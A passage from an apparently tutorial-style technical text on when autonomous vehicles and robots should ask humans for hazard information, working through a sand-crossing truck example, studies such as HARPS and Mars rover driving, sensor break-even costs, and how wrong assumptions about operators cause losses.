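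*MIGU* (Lu, Xiao and Hsu, 2026) applies the same one-step rule to a robot that works out which object a person is pointing at. The robot assigns a probability to each candidate and can ask one yes-or-no question about a feature such as colour or size. It asks only if the expected value after the answer, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than the value of acting on its best guess. If one object has a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, a question that separates them raises the chance of success from 0.6 to 1. The method relies on people always answering correctly, which is reasonable for the colour of a cup but not for soft sand.

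A planner that looks only one question ahead can also miss a useful pair of questions. Suppose the prior is 0.30 and the truck can consult two operators whose errors are independent. As before, one "examined and clear" report lowers the probability to 0.083, and two lower it to 0.019. The truck would detour whatever the first operator found, so a one-step planner would not ask her. If the truck asks her anyway, and asks the second operator only after a clear finding from the first, the expected cost is 4.71 including fees, slightly less than the detour's 5.

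A planner that keeps a belief state can still fail if it takes a shortcut in its calculations. Burks and colleagues warn against QMDP, a method that works out the best plan for each possible state and averages the results. It assumes that the true state will be known after the next step, whatever the truck does. If the truck has a fourth action, waiting at the fork without penalty, QMDP gives waiting an expected penalty of 0.5, because under that assumption the truck will then know whether to detour. Asking has an expected penalty of 1.5. The truck therefore waits, learns nothing and gets the same scores again, so it never leaves.

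### Hazards that share a cause

Suppose a longer route crosses two stretches of the same bog, so that both are soft or neither is. The chance that they are soft is still 0.10. Bogging down ends the trip, so the user can lose 100 only once, and the expected loss from crossing is 10. The penalty design puts a penalty of 10 on each stretch, for a total of 20. If the user loses 15 by taking the detour around the bog, the truck takes it, and on each such trip she loses 5 more than the expected loss from crossing.

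Most of this error comes from the shared cause. If the two stretches were independent, the expected loss would be $100 \times (1 - 0.9^2) = 19$, so adding the penalties would be nearly right. Adding them would be exactly right, even if both stretches crossed the same bog, if somebody pulled the truck out each time and the user lost another 100 at the next stretch, because the expected loss would then be $0.10 \times 200 = 20$.

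Separate penalties also leave out evidence from the truck's own driving. Once the truck has crossed one half of the bog safely, the other half must be firm too. But unless the software links the two halves, the penalty of 10 stays on the second one, and if taking a gravel spur around it lowers the reward by only 5, the truck will take the spur unnecessarily.

Treating a shared hazard as two separate ones can also make a plan look too safe. Suppose two trucks carry water to the camp across different parts of the bog, and the camp runs short only if both get stuck. If the hazards in the two parts were independent, the chance of that would be 1 in 100. Because the trucks face the same hazard, the chance is 1 in 10, and the second truck adds no protection against sand.

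The shared cause does make questions more useful. When the detour costs 15, asking the operator to examine either half lowers the expected cost from 10 to 4.875, including the fee of 1. If she finds that half clear, asking about the other would save only about 0.8 more, which is less than the fee.

The simplest fix is to treat the bog as a single hazard and penalize the truck at most once per trip for entering it. This works when someone has drawn the bog's outline on the map. More often, the truck has a report about one place and has to decide how far the bog extends.

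### Carrying a report over to nearby ground

Soft sand comes in patches, so a report about place A should also change the probability at place B nearby. In one simple model, two places $d$ metres apart belong to the same patch with probability

$$k = e^{-d/L},$$

where $L$ sets the typical size of a patch. If they share a patch, they are both soft or both firm. If not, B is soft with the prior probability $p$, whatever A is like. When evidence has moved the probability at A from $p$ to $q$, the probability at B becomes

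$$P(\text{sand at B}) = k\,q + (1-k)\,p = p + k\,(q - p).$$

The shared bog is the case $k = 1$. With the usual operator and $L$ set to 100 m, another invented figure, the model gives these results:

| Distance from A | $k$ | Sand at B after a report at A | Sand at B after "examined and clear" at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1 | 0.64 | 0.023 |
| 25 m | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.040 |
| 50 m | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.053 |
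| 100 m | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.072 |
| 200 m | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.090 |

A clear finding justifies driving on unexamined ground up to about 43 m away. Reports of sand apply at greater distances. In a district where only 2% of the ground is soft, the truck normally crosses, but one report should make it avoid ground up to about 200 m away.

The model can also save the operator some work. If she finds two places 100 m apart clear, and her errors at the two places are independent, the probability of sand halfway between them is 0.028, so the truck can cross without her examining the middle. If she judged both places from the same poor photograph, the probability is higher.

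The designer can estimate $k$ by surveying pairs of places. If $L$ is 100 m, then among pairs 50 m apart in which one place is soft, the other should be soft about 65% of the time. Real patches are rarely round, and windblown sand may extend much further along the wind than across it, so $L$ should differ by direction. Patches also have edges, so the designer might reasonably set $k$ close to zero across a boundary where the map changes from pale ground to dark. The neighbourhood term in Gelfand and Shirota's regression serves a similar purpose when the prior depends on many map features.

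The computation needed to plan over a whole map grows quickly with the number of stretches that may be soft or firm. Twenty such stretches have more than a million combinations, and the planner needs a probability for each one unless we can assume that the stretches are independent or have some other simple structure.

### HARPS: a drone that asks where to look

Burks and colleagues' HARPS (Human-Assisted Robotic Planning and Sensing) is also a large test of a planner that decides when to ask a person for more evidence.

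The search took place in a simulated area one kilometre square, with a farm, a neighbourhood, hills and rivers. A drone flying at about 15 metres per second had to get within 75 metres of a target on the ground and have it in its camera's field of view. The target could drive faster than the drone on the roads or move slowly on foot anywhere else. The drone started with only a rough map, but its human partner could watch live cameras around the area and add labelled sketches to the map.

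The drone represents its belief as a large set of weighted guesses about the target's position. When the person makes a statement, the software multiplies the weight of each guess by the probability that someone would say this if the target were there. To allow for mistakes, it spreads some of the probability evenly over the other possible answers. The even spread is crude, since people presumably confuse north with northeast more often than with south. The belief also includes whether the target is on a road, so the drone can ask about that too.

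At every step, the planner, POMCP, chooses a movement and either one question or none. Catching the target adds 100 to the reward, and each question subtracts 1. POMCP simulates many possible futures from the current belief, including the answers it might get, and picks the combination with the highest average reward. The drone therefore asks a question when the simulated answers increase the reward from its later movements by more than the penalty for asking. The truck made the same comparison when it asked about the shortcut.

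Burks and colleagues first replaced the person with a program that answered 90% of questions and was right 90% of the time. In 250 runs with a ten-minute limit, the drone caught the target 82% of the time, compared with 63% without help. In a separate comparison, with 100 runs per method, the drone planned its next step while still flying the current one. It caught the target in 85% of runs when it divided its planning time among the observations it might receive, and in 76% when it planned without anticipating them.

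They also varied the simulated person's accuracy and the accuracy the planner assumed. A person who was right half the time did not help significantly. One who was right 30% of the time could still help, because the planner could assume the opposite of her answers. The drone did slightly better when the assumed accuracy was too low than when it was too high. This gives a truck's designer some reason to choose a hit rate from the lower end of the plausible range.

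Then 36 people each helped the drone in three searches of up to 15 minutes, in random order. In one search they could only answer the drone's questions, in another they could only volunteer information, and in the third they could do both.

| Help from a person | Target caught | Average time when caught |
|---|---|---|
| None (40 runs) | 47.5% | 338 s |
| Answers to questions only | 77.8% | 303 s |
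| Volunteered statements only | 88.9% | 313 s |
| Both | 97.2% | 305 s |

The figure without help comes from the paper's text. The paper's results table gives 45.5%, which is impossible with 40 runs. Every kind of human help beat no help by a wide margin, but the times did not differ significantly. The difference between answering and volunteering is four captures in 36, which could easily be chance.

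The baseline had neither the person nor the cameras she watched. The experiment therefore shows that the drone could use what people saw, but not how much of the gain came from planning the questions well. A comparison with a drone that asked at fixed intervals would have helped answer that.

People answered only 57% of the questions on average, and some said they had trouble noticing when the drone asked one. More accurate people tended to catch the target sooner, though accuracy explained only about a tenth of the variation in catch time. How often people answered made no clear difference. One participant knowingly gave false information to steer the drone away from a town, which is an early sign that people may use reports to get the behaviour they want.

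Too many sketches also caused trouble. Of the four searches with the most sketches, the drone failed to catch the target in three, which had 11, 13 and 14 sketches. Each sketch added possible questions, and the planner had to spread its simulations across all of them. Several participants were also frustrated because the drone seemed to ignore them, though it was sometimes flying to cut off the target's escape. An operator who has just reported firm ground may feel the same when the truck detours because of sand further along, so the screen should show the reason for the detour.

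### Choosing what to ask, and when

A vehicle can keep the number of questions manageable by asking only about places that could change its route. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, built a drone that does this for obstacles such as fire, smoke and netting, which it may or may not be able to pass. It first finds the candidate paths and records which obstacles would have to be passable for each. It doesn't ask about obstacles that lie on none of these paths. The drone then uses dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from every possible set of answers, to find the order of questions that is likely to need the least questioning. Each round of questions adds a penalty of 10, plus 1 for each obstacle in it, so it is sometimes better to ask about two obstacles together.

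In an indoor test with three spoken commands, this drone asked an average of 1.3 questions per task, while a version that asked about every uncertainty averaged 2.7. Both always succeeded, but a version that never asked succeeded on only one command in three. Some questions were about which box the person meant, so the result isn't only about obstacles. In 25 simulated scenarios, the version that never asked succeeded in 71% of the simple cases and 40% of the complex ones, while the other two versions succeeded every time.

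This is the closest of the recent systems to a truck that asks about sand, but three of its assumptions would cause problems for the truck. It takes every answer as true. It gives each obstacle an independent probability, so after hearing that one half of a bog is firm, it would still ask about the other half. And it keeps asking until only one path fits the answers, because it minimises the question fees without weighing them against what a better path would save. With a fee of 10, the truck would ask a question even if the answer could save it only 5 on the detour.

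A robot can also learn from past missions when to ask. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on 134 simulated missions in tunnel-like spaces. The robot tends to ask when the policy predicts that it would make little progress alone and that a person's help would add a lot. Twenty people then supervised a four-legged robot outdoors for three ten-minute sessions while also checking the objects it had detected.

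With the learned policy, the robot sent an average of 10.7 alerts per session, compared with 17.0 for a rule that sent an alert whenever the robot stopped moving or stopped covering new ground. The robot explored 678 square metres with the learned policy, 596 with the rule and 569 with no alerts. People reported the lowest workload with the learned policy, but their trust in the robot did not differ significantly.

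The people in this study helped the robot by placing waypoints for it to drive to. A waypoint gets the robot past the current obstacle but, unlike a hazard report, gives it no information to use on the next trip. The policy also relies on signs of trouble such as slow progress, which a truck heading for hidden sand would not show until its wheels sank. A learned policy for the truck would therefore need the probability of sand as one of its inputs.

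*Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (2025) describes a different kind of planner, built on a large language model, that explicitly seeks information when it is uncertain about its observations or the effects of its actions. The paper also formally connects this kind of planning to POMDPs. A language model could help word a question to a farmer, but the designer should still calculate the fee and the expected saving separately, so that somebody can check them.

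The unknown fact can be about the user instead of the ground. Researchers study this case as an *assistance game*, in which a person and an assistant work towards the same goal but only the person knows what it is. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) points out that such games are hard to scale up because the assistant has to plan under uncertainty and needs an accurate model of the person. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) studies a repeated version in which the person observes a hidden state of the world and the assistant observes only the person's actions. This is much like an operator who can see the sand and a truck that receives only her reports.

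A belief state can include uncertainty about both the ground and the user's loss from bogging down, so the planner can compare the value of asking about each. For the user whose loss is equally likely to be 20 or 80, asking about the loss is worth 1.5 before any fee. Asking the operator to examine the ground is worth 3.375, so at equal fees the truck should ask about the ground. After either answer, the better route no longer depends on whether the loss is 20 or 80, so the truck has no reason to ask about the loss as well.

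## Deciding whether to build a sensor instead

One answer from the operator can easily be worth its fee, but the fees add up when a truck makes the same kind of choice thousands of times. Over a long enough period, buying a sensor that detects soft sand would be cheaper.

### The break-even point

Suppose such a sensor has a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02, and checks every stretch before the truck chooses its route. In a thousand decisions, it raises an alarm on 95 of the 100 soft stretches and 18 of the 900 firm ones. The 113 detours cost 565, and bogging down on the 5 stretches it misses costs 500, so the expected cost is 1.065 per decision.

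With a coverage record, the operator's reports reduced the cost per decision to 3.575, excluding her time. If her time costs 0.5 per decision, the total is 4.075, and the sensor saves 3.01 per decision. At a price of 3,010, about the cost of thirty recoveries, the sensor pays for itself after 1,000 decisions.

Part of the sensor's advantage is that it checks every stretch. If the operator examined all of them instead of 60%, her reports would bring the cost to 2.625, plus 0.83 for her time at the same rate of pay. The sensor would then need about 1,260 decisions to break even.

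For any detector that checks every stretch, with hit rate $h$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the expected cost per decision is

$$5\,(0.10h + 0.90f) + 100 \times 0.10\,(1-h) = 10 - 9.5h + 4.5f,$$

provided that the truck detours after an alarm and crosses otherwise. The hit rate therefore matters about twice as much as the false-alarm rate, point for point. If the sensor scored 0.95 on a test track but manages only 0.80 on real ground, the cost rises to 2.49 and the break-even point moves to about 1,900 decisions.

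Once the truck has the sensor, the operator's reports add little, even if her errors are independent of the sensor's. After an alarm, the probability of sand is 0.84. If she examines the stretch and finds it clear, the probability falls only to 0.53, so the truck still detours. She helps only when she reports sand that the sensor missed, which saves about 0.096 per decision, much less than the 0.5 her time costs. The reporting tool is still worth keeping, because reports phoned in by an unpaid farmer cost the user almost nothing.

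### Using the sensors the truck already has

The truck may already record something that correlates with soft sand. In the earlier example with pale and dark ground, a truck that detoured around pale ground and crossed dark ground had an expected cost of 3. Colour served as a crude sand detector, with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.13. It is better than the operator's reports because it covers all the ground and takes none of her time.

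Colour also shows where her time would help most. If she examines 600 of the 800 dark stretches and none of the pale ones, the cost, including her time, falls to 2.51. The table treats colour as free because the truck's map already shows it, and its totals include the price of the sensor.

| Source of information | Cost per decision | 200 decisions | 1,000 decisions | 5,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
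| Prior only | 5.00 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Operator's reports | 4.075 | 815 | 4,075 | 20,375 |
| Ground colour | 3.00 | 600 | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| Colour, with reports on dark ground | 2.51 | 501 | 2,506 | 12,531 |
| Sensor | 1.065 | 3,223 | 4,075 | 8,335 |
| Sensor and operator's reports | 1.47 | 3,304 | 4,479 | 10,357 |

The sensor recovers its cost after about 2,090 decisions when the alternative is using colour and reports together. A designer who compares it only with reports would add it too early.

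Wheel slip is another surrogate feature. Suppose a slip check lets the truck back out of soft sand half the time, with a loss of 10 instead of 100. The average loss on soft sand falls to 55, and the threshold for detouring rises from 0.05 to about 0.09. If the operator reports nothing and nobody knows where she looked, the probability of soft sand is 0.056, which is now low enough to justify crossing. Using her reports then gives an average loss per decision of 3.24 without a coverage record and 3.04 with one, not counting her time. A slip check can therefore provide much of the benefit of a coverage record, and it may need only software.

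### Rare hazards, short missions and new hazards

If only 2% of the ground is soft, the truck normally crosses, at an expected cost of 2. Reports lower this to 1.74, including the operator's time, and the sensor lowers it to 0.29. The saving per decision is smaller than before, so the sensor takes about twice as long to pay for itself.

If the probability of sand is 1%, paying the operator costs more than it saves, and it would take about 3,750 decisions for the sensor to work out better than crossing without checking. If the probability is 1 in 1,000, it rises to only 0.045 after an alarm, so the truck should cross anyway and the sensor is worthless. But if the loss from bogging down were higher, at 1,000, the same sensor would save about 0.85 per decision on that ground.

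For a mission of 200 decisions, the sensor is the second-worst option in the table, ahead of only the sensor with reports. In a fleet, several trucks can use one hazard report, but each truck needs its own sensor. If five trucks share every report before it goes out of date, the operator's time falls to 0.1 per decision and each sensor breaks even after about 1,150 decisions.

Reports are most useful when a new kind of hazard appears. A sand sensor can't tell whether a flood has made a ford too deep. Suppose one ford in ten is too deep, the losses are the same as for sand, and a depth sensor takes six months to build. The truck makes ten decisions a day, or about 1,800 in six months. The operator can start reporting on the first day, and reports reduce losses by an average of 0.925 per decision, or about 1,665 in total.

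### Range, delay and lost connections

The calculation assumed that the sensor detects sand from the fork. If it detects sand only from 30 metres away, the truck has to start along the shortcut and turn back if the alarm sounds. If turning back and detouring costs 13, the expected cost of using the sensor rises to 1.97, and the sensor needs about 1,430 decisions to break even. An operator can examine the photograph the evening before, though it may take her an hour.

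| | Sensor | Ground colour | Operator's reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | 3,010 | Low if the map shows it | Reporting software |
| Delay | None within its range | None | Minutes to hours, often before the trip |
| Coverage | Ground within range | All mapped ground | 60% of stretches |
| Hit rate, false-alarm rate | 0.95, 0.02 | 0.80, 0.13 | 0.80, 0.05 where she looks |
| If the connection fails | Keeps working | Keeps working | Truck falls back on old reports and the prior |

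If the connection is down on one trip in five, the expected cost of relying on reports rises from 3.575 to 3.86, not counting the operator's time. Losing only part of a message is much worse. If the truck receives the mark showing that the operator has examined a tile but not her report of sand there, its software will treat the soft tile as clear. If this happened to every report, the expected cost would be 8, well above the 5 for ignoring her altogether. The software should therefore send each tile's coverage mark and any reports about it in a single message.

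### Human and onboard judgement on Mars

*Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers* (Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone, 2007) describes how engineers divided the work of finding hazards between themselves and NASA's Spirit and Opportunity rovers, which landed on Mars in January 2004. Radio signals took 8 to 42 minutes round trip, and the team usually sent commands once per Martian day, or *sol*, so nobody could steer live. The team could either plan an exact path from the rover's photographs, called a directed drive, or let the rover's software choose a path.

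The software used stereo cameras to measure the shape of the ground and check it for steep slopes, rough patches and steps. It could not recognise sand by its appearance. It was also slow, at 10 to 36 metres an hour compared with up to 124 for a directed drive, and energy and temperature limits typically left an hour and a half to two hours of driving per sol. On level ground, the team therefore used a directed drive as far as people could judge the ground from photographs, then let the software take over.

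Early in the mission, people often took up to ten hours to plan a drive of 20 to 40 metres. Later, two to four hours were often enough for more than 100 metres. Few truck owners would pay for that much planning, but the mission had more engineering time than driving time. The decision depends on how much an hour of the operator's time costs compared with an hour of the vehicle's.

On steep slopes the engineers also drew *keep-out zones*, areas the rover had to stop short of. The rover measured its position by tracking features in its images, so it could stay out of the zones even when its wheels slipped. A keep-out zone is a command and doesn't record why the ground is dangerous. The missing reason matters less when engineers draw up a new plan for each drive than when a truck keeps the same map for months.

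People were good at spotting sandy ground, but they couldn't always tell how a Mars rover would handle it. Spirit once made no progress on a 16-degree slope, then slipped only 20% on a 19-degree slope a few metres further on that looked the same. Opportunity had crossed many sand ripples without trouble before one buried its wheels more than halfway on sol 446, in 2005, and planners spent weeks getting it out. In 2009 Spirit broke through a crust into soft sand and never got free. Studying surface photographs more carefully doesn't remove this kind of error, so a designer whose operators keep missing the same sort of ground may need a sensor that measures something other than how the surface looks.

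The rovers also used surrogate sensing. On some drives, Spirit compared its wheel rotations with its actual movement and stopped if it was slipping too much. An early limit of 40% slip stopped it too often, so the engineers raised the limit to nearly 100%. On sol 454 the check stopped Spirit after detecting more than 90% slip, but only once the rover had driven onto the bad ground and its wheels had dug in by almost their own radius. Spirit then retreated and looked for another route.

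Biesiadecki and colleagues think people's great strength is how fast they adapt. On sol 339 a potato-sized rock jammed one of Spirit's wheels, and the team needed a week to get it out. When the rover reached similar ground more than 100 sols later, the team knew to add a slip check. People could change a drive plan within days or weeks, while new flight software took months to a year. The engineers wanted software that could learn what slippery ground looks like, possibly with a lot of human help.

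Onboard sensing had a clear advantage on ground that nobody had photographed up close. On sol 109, Spirit drove over a crest into such ground, and its software steered around large rocks. Because this example comes from an account of running a mission, it doesn't show how either method would have done alone on the same ground, but it does suggest that the best choice can change within a single drive.

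### Probing the ground before asking

A robot can also try its own sensors first and ask a person only if they fail. *Controlling Robot Morphology from Incomplete Measurements* (Pecka, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2016) describes a tracked search-and-rescue robot with four movable flippers. Its laser scanner can't measure the ground under water, so the map around the robot has gaps. For each of five flipper positions, the software estimates the probability that the position is safe, averaging over what the unmeasured ground might be like. If no position is likely enough to be safe, the robot stops and feels the ground with its arm. If there is still no safe position once the gaps are filled, it asks the operator to control the flippers.

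The researchers compared averaging over the gaps with filling them in by interpolation. The two did about equally well until more than 40% of the map was missing. Beyond that, the interpolating versions chose a safe position only 40% to 50% of the time, while the averaging versions stayed much more accurate. When the whole map was missing, interpolation produced flat ground, which is the same mistake as treating the operator's silence as a sign that the ground is firm.

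Pecka and colleagues say that probing is slow but worth the time when the robot needs it. They tested their probing strategies by hiding parts of recorded maps and revealing the true heights, so the results show which places to touch first but not how reliably the arm measures. For soft sand, a probe would also have to measure how much weight the ground can bear.

### A drone and a ground robot

In *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments*, Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) tested a system that divides the work differently. A person gives the ground robot a mission in ordinary language, and a drone maps roads and relevant objects from above. A language model plans the robot's route on that map.

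In the first of two demonstrations at an urban office park, the ground robot travelled 765 metres and drove itself 90% of the time. People took over mainly because of moving obstacles, such as buses and trucks, or small obstacles that the robot's detector missed, such as puddles and potholes. In the second, the robot travelled 695 metres and drove itself 93% of the time, but it failed to detect a kerb and tried to drive over it.

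The percentages measure time, not the number of hazards the robot missed. A person may need ten seconds to steer around a pothole that would have ended the mission. In the first demonstration, a person drove manually for about three and a half of the 35 minutes, and some of that was for traffic.

In a separate test, the robot had to find and inspect a simulated chemical spill. It succeeded in all three runs with a full map made from satellite images, in five of six with the drone's map, and in none of three without a map. In other tests, the researchers gave the robot a satellite-based map mainly to keep it away from ditches it could not detect. That map served the same purpose as hazard reports made before the trip.

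One of those missions failed because the robot lost its connection to the language model, which ran on a remote server. Adding a model can therefore leave a vehicle as dependent on communication as it would be with an operator.

### What remote staff do for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies employ people to help driverless cars remotely, but publish little about how often the cars need help. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving vehicle companies, including the truck developer Aurora, how often this happens. All seven refused to say, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Markey wants stricter rules for the industry, but the companies' published replies support him on this point. For example, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) says only that the frequency "varies".

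Waymo's published figures give a rough upper limit on the remote help each ride receives. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty at any time, for 3,000 vehicles that provide more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, or less than 1.8 minutes per ride. The true figure must be lower, since staff also wait between requests and some deal with emergencies. If an average request took 30 seconds, there could be at most about 3.5 per ride on average. So Waymo's cars drive themselves most of the time, but the figures don't rule out frequent short requests.

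Motional's letter, which the senator's office published with Interiano's, shows how remote work changes as software improves. In 2022, about 90% of the company's remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles. The share is now about 6%, which Motional attributes to better lane changes and other avoidance skills. If the number of other interactions stayed the same, those involving stationary obstacles fell by more than 99%. Even if the others grew tenfold, those involving obstacles fell by about 93%. This fits the break-even calculation, in which a common and recurring problem is the best candidate for automation.

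Remote staff mostly advise the vehicle on what to do. At Motional, the car stops and sends a description of the situation with a planned response, and the agent approves the plan or suggests another path. Aurora's staff provide context when a truck sends a query about something like an unusual road closure. At a few companies, staff can also make the car move. Tesla told the senator that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Some of Waymo's US staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour, though The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that this has happened only in training.

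In most of these cases, the vehicle has to detect a problem before it requests help. Waymo's staff don't continuously monitor its cars. The robotaxi model therefore works for a confusing scene that the vehicle can sense, but a hazard its sensors can't detect requires someone who can report it without being asked.

All seven companies also assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office cites a case in which a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on wrong information from a remote worker. A vehicle can reject advice only when it has evidence that the advice is wrong. If an operator wrongly tells the truck that soft ground is firm, its sensors cannot provide that evidence.

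Delay is less of a problem for hazard reports than for advice sent to robotaxis. Waymo reports typical one-way delays of 150 milliseconds for its US staff and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad, and the senator's office worries that advice may arrive too late in fast traffic. A report about tomorrow's route can take an hour to arrive. If the connection fails, several companies have their vehicles pull over or stop, but the truck can usually take the detour and carry on.

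### Software that reads the photograph

A *vision-language model* processes images and text together, so a user can describe what to look for in ordinary words. If such a model could find soft sand in an aerial photograph, it would examine every tile at almost no cost per decision. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05, it would need a hit rate of about 0.65 to match the operator's cost of 4.075, even though her hit rate is 0.80. It would need a hit rate of about 0.76 to match the cost of using ground colour alone.

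The drone used by Cladera and colleagues carried related software that outlines any object the user names. The software had no special training on the drone's images. On two flights, 82% and 85% of its detections were correct. The online workers in Rhodes and colleagues' first aerial search were right about 66% of the time, but the targets and images were different, so we can't conclude that the software is better. The drone's figures also leave out the objects it missed, so they don't give the hit rate, which a truck's designer needs most.

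Its map of roads is closer to the sand problem, because the robot treats a place marked as road as somewhere it can drive. Of these marks, 11% were wrong on one flight and 8% on the other. Error rates that high would make a finding of firm ground useless for the truck, which should cross only when the chance of sand is below 5%. The ground robot could often correct the drone's mistakes with its own sensors, but the truck cannot. Cladera and colleagues also point out that a road passable for one robot may not be passable for another, because a small robot struggles with potholes and kerbs.

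More promisingly, the drone could accept new object names during a mission. Biesiadecki and colleagues had to wait months for software that recognised a new hazard, which was a large part of the case for using people. A designer could now type "pale windblown sand across the track" and have a detector within minutes, though it might not find the sand. The drone's models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better, so a designer should test a current model on the same planted photographs as the operators.

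Even a mediocre model could help the operator use her time better. Suppose it has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.15, and that its errors are independent of hers. She should check the tiles that the model marks as clear, because checking its alarms would not change the truck's route. After an alarm, the probability of sand is 0.37, and if she finds the tile clear it is still 0.11, so the truck detours anyway. Each check of a tile marked clear saves about 1.69 and uses 0.83 worth of her time, and if she checks them all the expected cost falls to 2.40 per decision. The saving will be smaller if she and the model work from the same photograph.

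## How partial data leads the vehicle astray, and how to test for it

A truck that uses hazard reports correctly will still bog down sometimes. With the usual operator and a coverage record, it drives into sand on 12 of every thousand decisions, each time on a stretch that she examined and found clear. The chance of sand there was only 0.023, so crossing was the right choice all 12 times. Because a badly designed truck also bogs down, a single accident doesn't show whether the truck's design is at fault.

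### Ignorance and misalignment

A *loss from ignorance* is the part of the user's cost that the truck could not have avoided with the information it had. A *loss of alignment* is the part it could have avoided by using the same information better. With perfect knowledge of the ground, the user would pay 0.5 per decision, for one detour in ten trips. Anything above that splits into two parts:

$$\text{cost} - 0.5 = (\text{best} - 0.5) + (\text{cost} - \text{best}).$$

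Here "best" means the lowest expected cost any policy could achieve with the truck's percepts. The first bracket is the loss from ignorance, and the second is the loss of alignment.

| System | Cost | Best with the same information | Loss from ignorance | Loss of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-only reward | 10 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Prior only | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Reports, silence read as "safe" | 5.575 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.575 |
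| Reports with a coverage record | 3.575 | 3.575 | 3.075 | 0 |

More reports, better photographs or a sensor can reduce the loss from ignorance, but they may do nothing for a loss of alignment. For example, a perfect sand sensor would not help the truck with the time-only reward, because that reward takes no account of sand.

A truck that uses a wrong probability loses alignment, even if it has the user's losses right. The alignment proof requires a reward equal to the user's expected utility, and a truck with the wrong hit rate or prior calculates a different quantity.

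### An operator who misses more than the truck assumes

Suppose the truck assumes a hit rate of 0.8, but the operator finds only half of the soft stretches she examines. In a thousand decisions, she correctly reports 30 soft stretches and mistakenly reports 27 firm ones, and the 57 detours cost 285. She marks the other 30 soft stretches as clear, and the truck bogs down on all of them, which costs 3,000. The truck also detours around the 400 stretches she didn't examine, which costs another 2,000. The total is 5,285, or 5.285 per decision, which is worse than the 5.00 per decision if the truck ignored her.

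The true probability of sand on a stretch she has cleared is 0.055, just above the threshold, so a truck with the right hit rate would always detour. If the truck keeps crossing cleared ground, the cost depends on her true hit rate $h$ as follows:

$$\text{cost per decision} = 8.135 - 5.7h.$$

It reaches 5.00 at a hit rate of 0.55. Any assumed rate above 0.55 leads to the same routes, so the designer mainly needs to know whether the true rate is above or below 0.55.

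Underrating the user is harder to notice than overrating her. If the true rate is 0.8 and the truck assumes 0.5, it always detours and the user pays 5.00 instead of 3.575. That loss of alignment is 1.425, five times the loss from overrating her by the same amount. But the truck never bogs down, so nobody investigates. A designer can look for this mistake by checking whether her findings ever change the route. Burks and colleagues' results favoured a low estimate of a person's accuracy, but a designer who sets it too low will pay an operator whose findings have no effect.

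If the operator's hit rate is overestimated, the recovery log should show more recoveries than expected. In 200 crossings of cleared ground, the truck should bog down about 5 times if her hit rate is 0.8 and about 11 times if it is 0.5. Testing her with planted photographs can reveal the problem sooner. The designer should repeat that test periodically, because people miss more targets when targets become rarer, and a new season may change how sand looks from above.

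### A wrong prior

With the usual operator, crossing a stretch that she examined and found clear is right for any prior up to 0.20. If her false-alarm rate stays at 0.05, the upper limit for other hit rates is

$$p_{\max} = \frac{0.05}{1.05 - h}.$$

This gives 0.33 for a hit rate of 0.9, but only 0.11 for a hit rate of 0.6. An assumed prior of 0.10 can therefore be too low by half without doing harm on cleared ground if the operator's hit rate is 0.9, but there is almost no room for error if it is 0.6.

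The usual threshold of 0.05 applies on unexamined ground, so when the true prior is between 0.05 and 0.20, the truck is right both to cross cleared ground and to detour around everything else.

The next table shows what happens outside that range and what the logs would contain. In every row, the truck assumes a prior of 0.10 and a hit rate of 0.8.

| True situation | Reports per 100 examined stretches | Bog-downs per 100 crossings of cleared ground | Cost per decision | Best with the same information |
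|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 12.5 | 2.3 | 3.575 | 3.575 |
| Hit rate 0.5 | 9.5 | 5.5 | 5.285 | 5.00 |
| Prior 0.30 | 27.5 | 8.3 | 6.425 | 5.00 |
| Prior 0.02 | 6.5 | 0.4 | 2.435 | 1.235 |

An overrated operator and an unusually sandy district both cause too many bog-downs on cleared ground, but an overrated operator sends fewer reports than expected, while a sandy district produces more. The designer needs to check both bog-downs and reports, because two errors can cancel out in one of the counts. If the true prior were 0.30 and the true hit rate 0.3, the operator would report 12.5 of every 100 stretches, exactly as expected, but the truck would bog down on 24 of every 100 crossings of cleared ground.

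When the prior is too high, as in the last row, the truck has few accidents but wastes money on detours. The remedy is to estimate the prior separately for each district and type of ground, and to update it as trip records come in.

### What the operator thinks the vehicle can see

Operators also decide which hazards are worth reporting. Suppose the operator believes the truck's cameras recognise obvious sand, such as a bright dune across the track. She reports the faint patches, leaves out the dune, and marks the tile as examined. The software then treats the dune as cleared ground.

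If the user notices 80% of soft stretches but leaves out a third of those because she thinks the truck can detect them, her effective hit rate is 0.53. The cost per decision rises to 5.095, so she would again do better without the reports. An ordinary test would probably miss the problem, because her eyesight matches the truck's assumption. If the designer tells her to mark all the sand in a set of test photographs, she will include the dunes she leaves out of her reports and score 0.8.

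*Goal Alignment* (2023) argues that most work on value alignment overlooks a similar problem with rewards, that an agent given a person's objective may not behave as that person expects. It proposes an interactive algorithm that can work out the user's true goal even from information she gave under mistaken beliefs about the agent.

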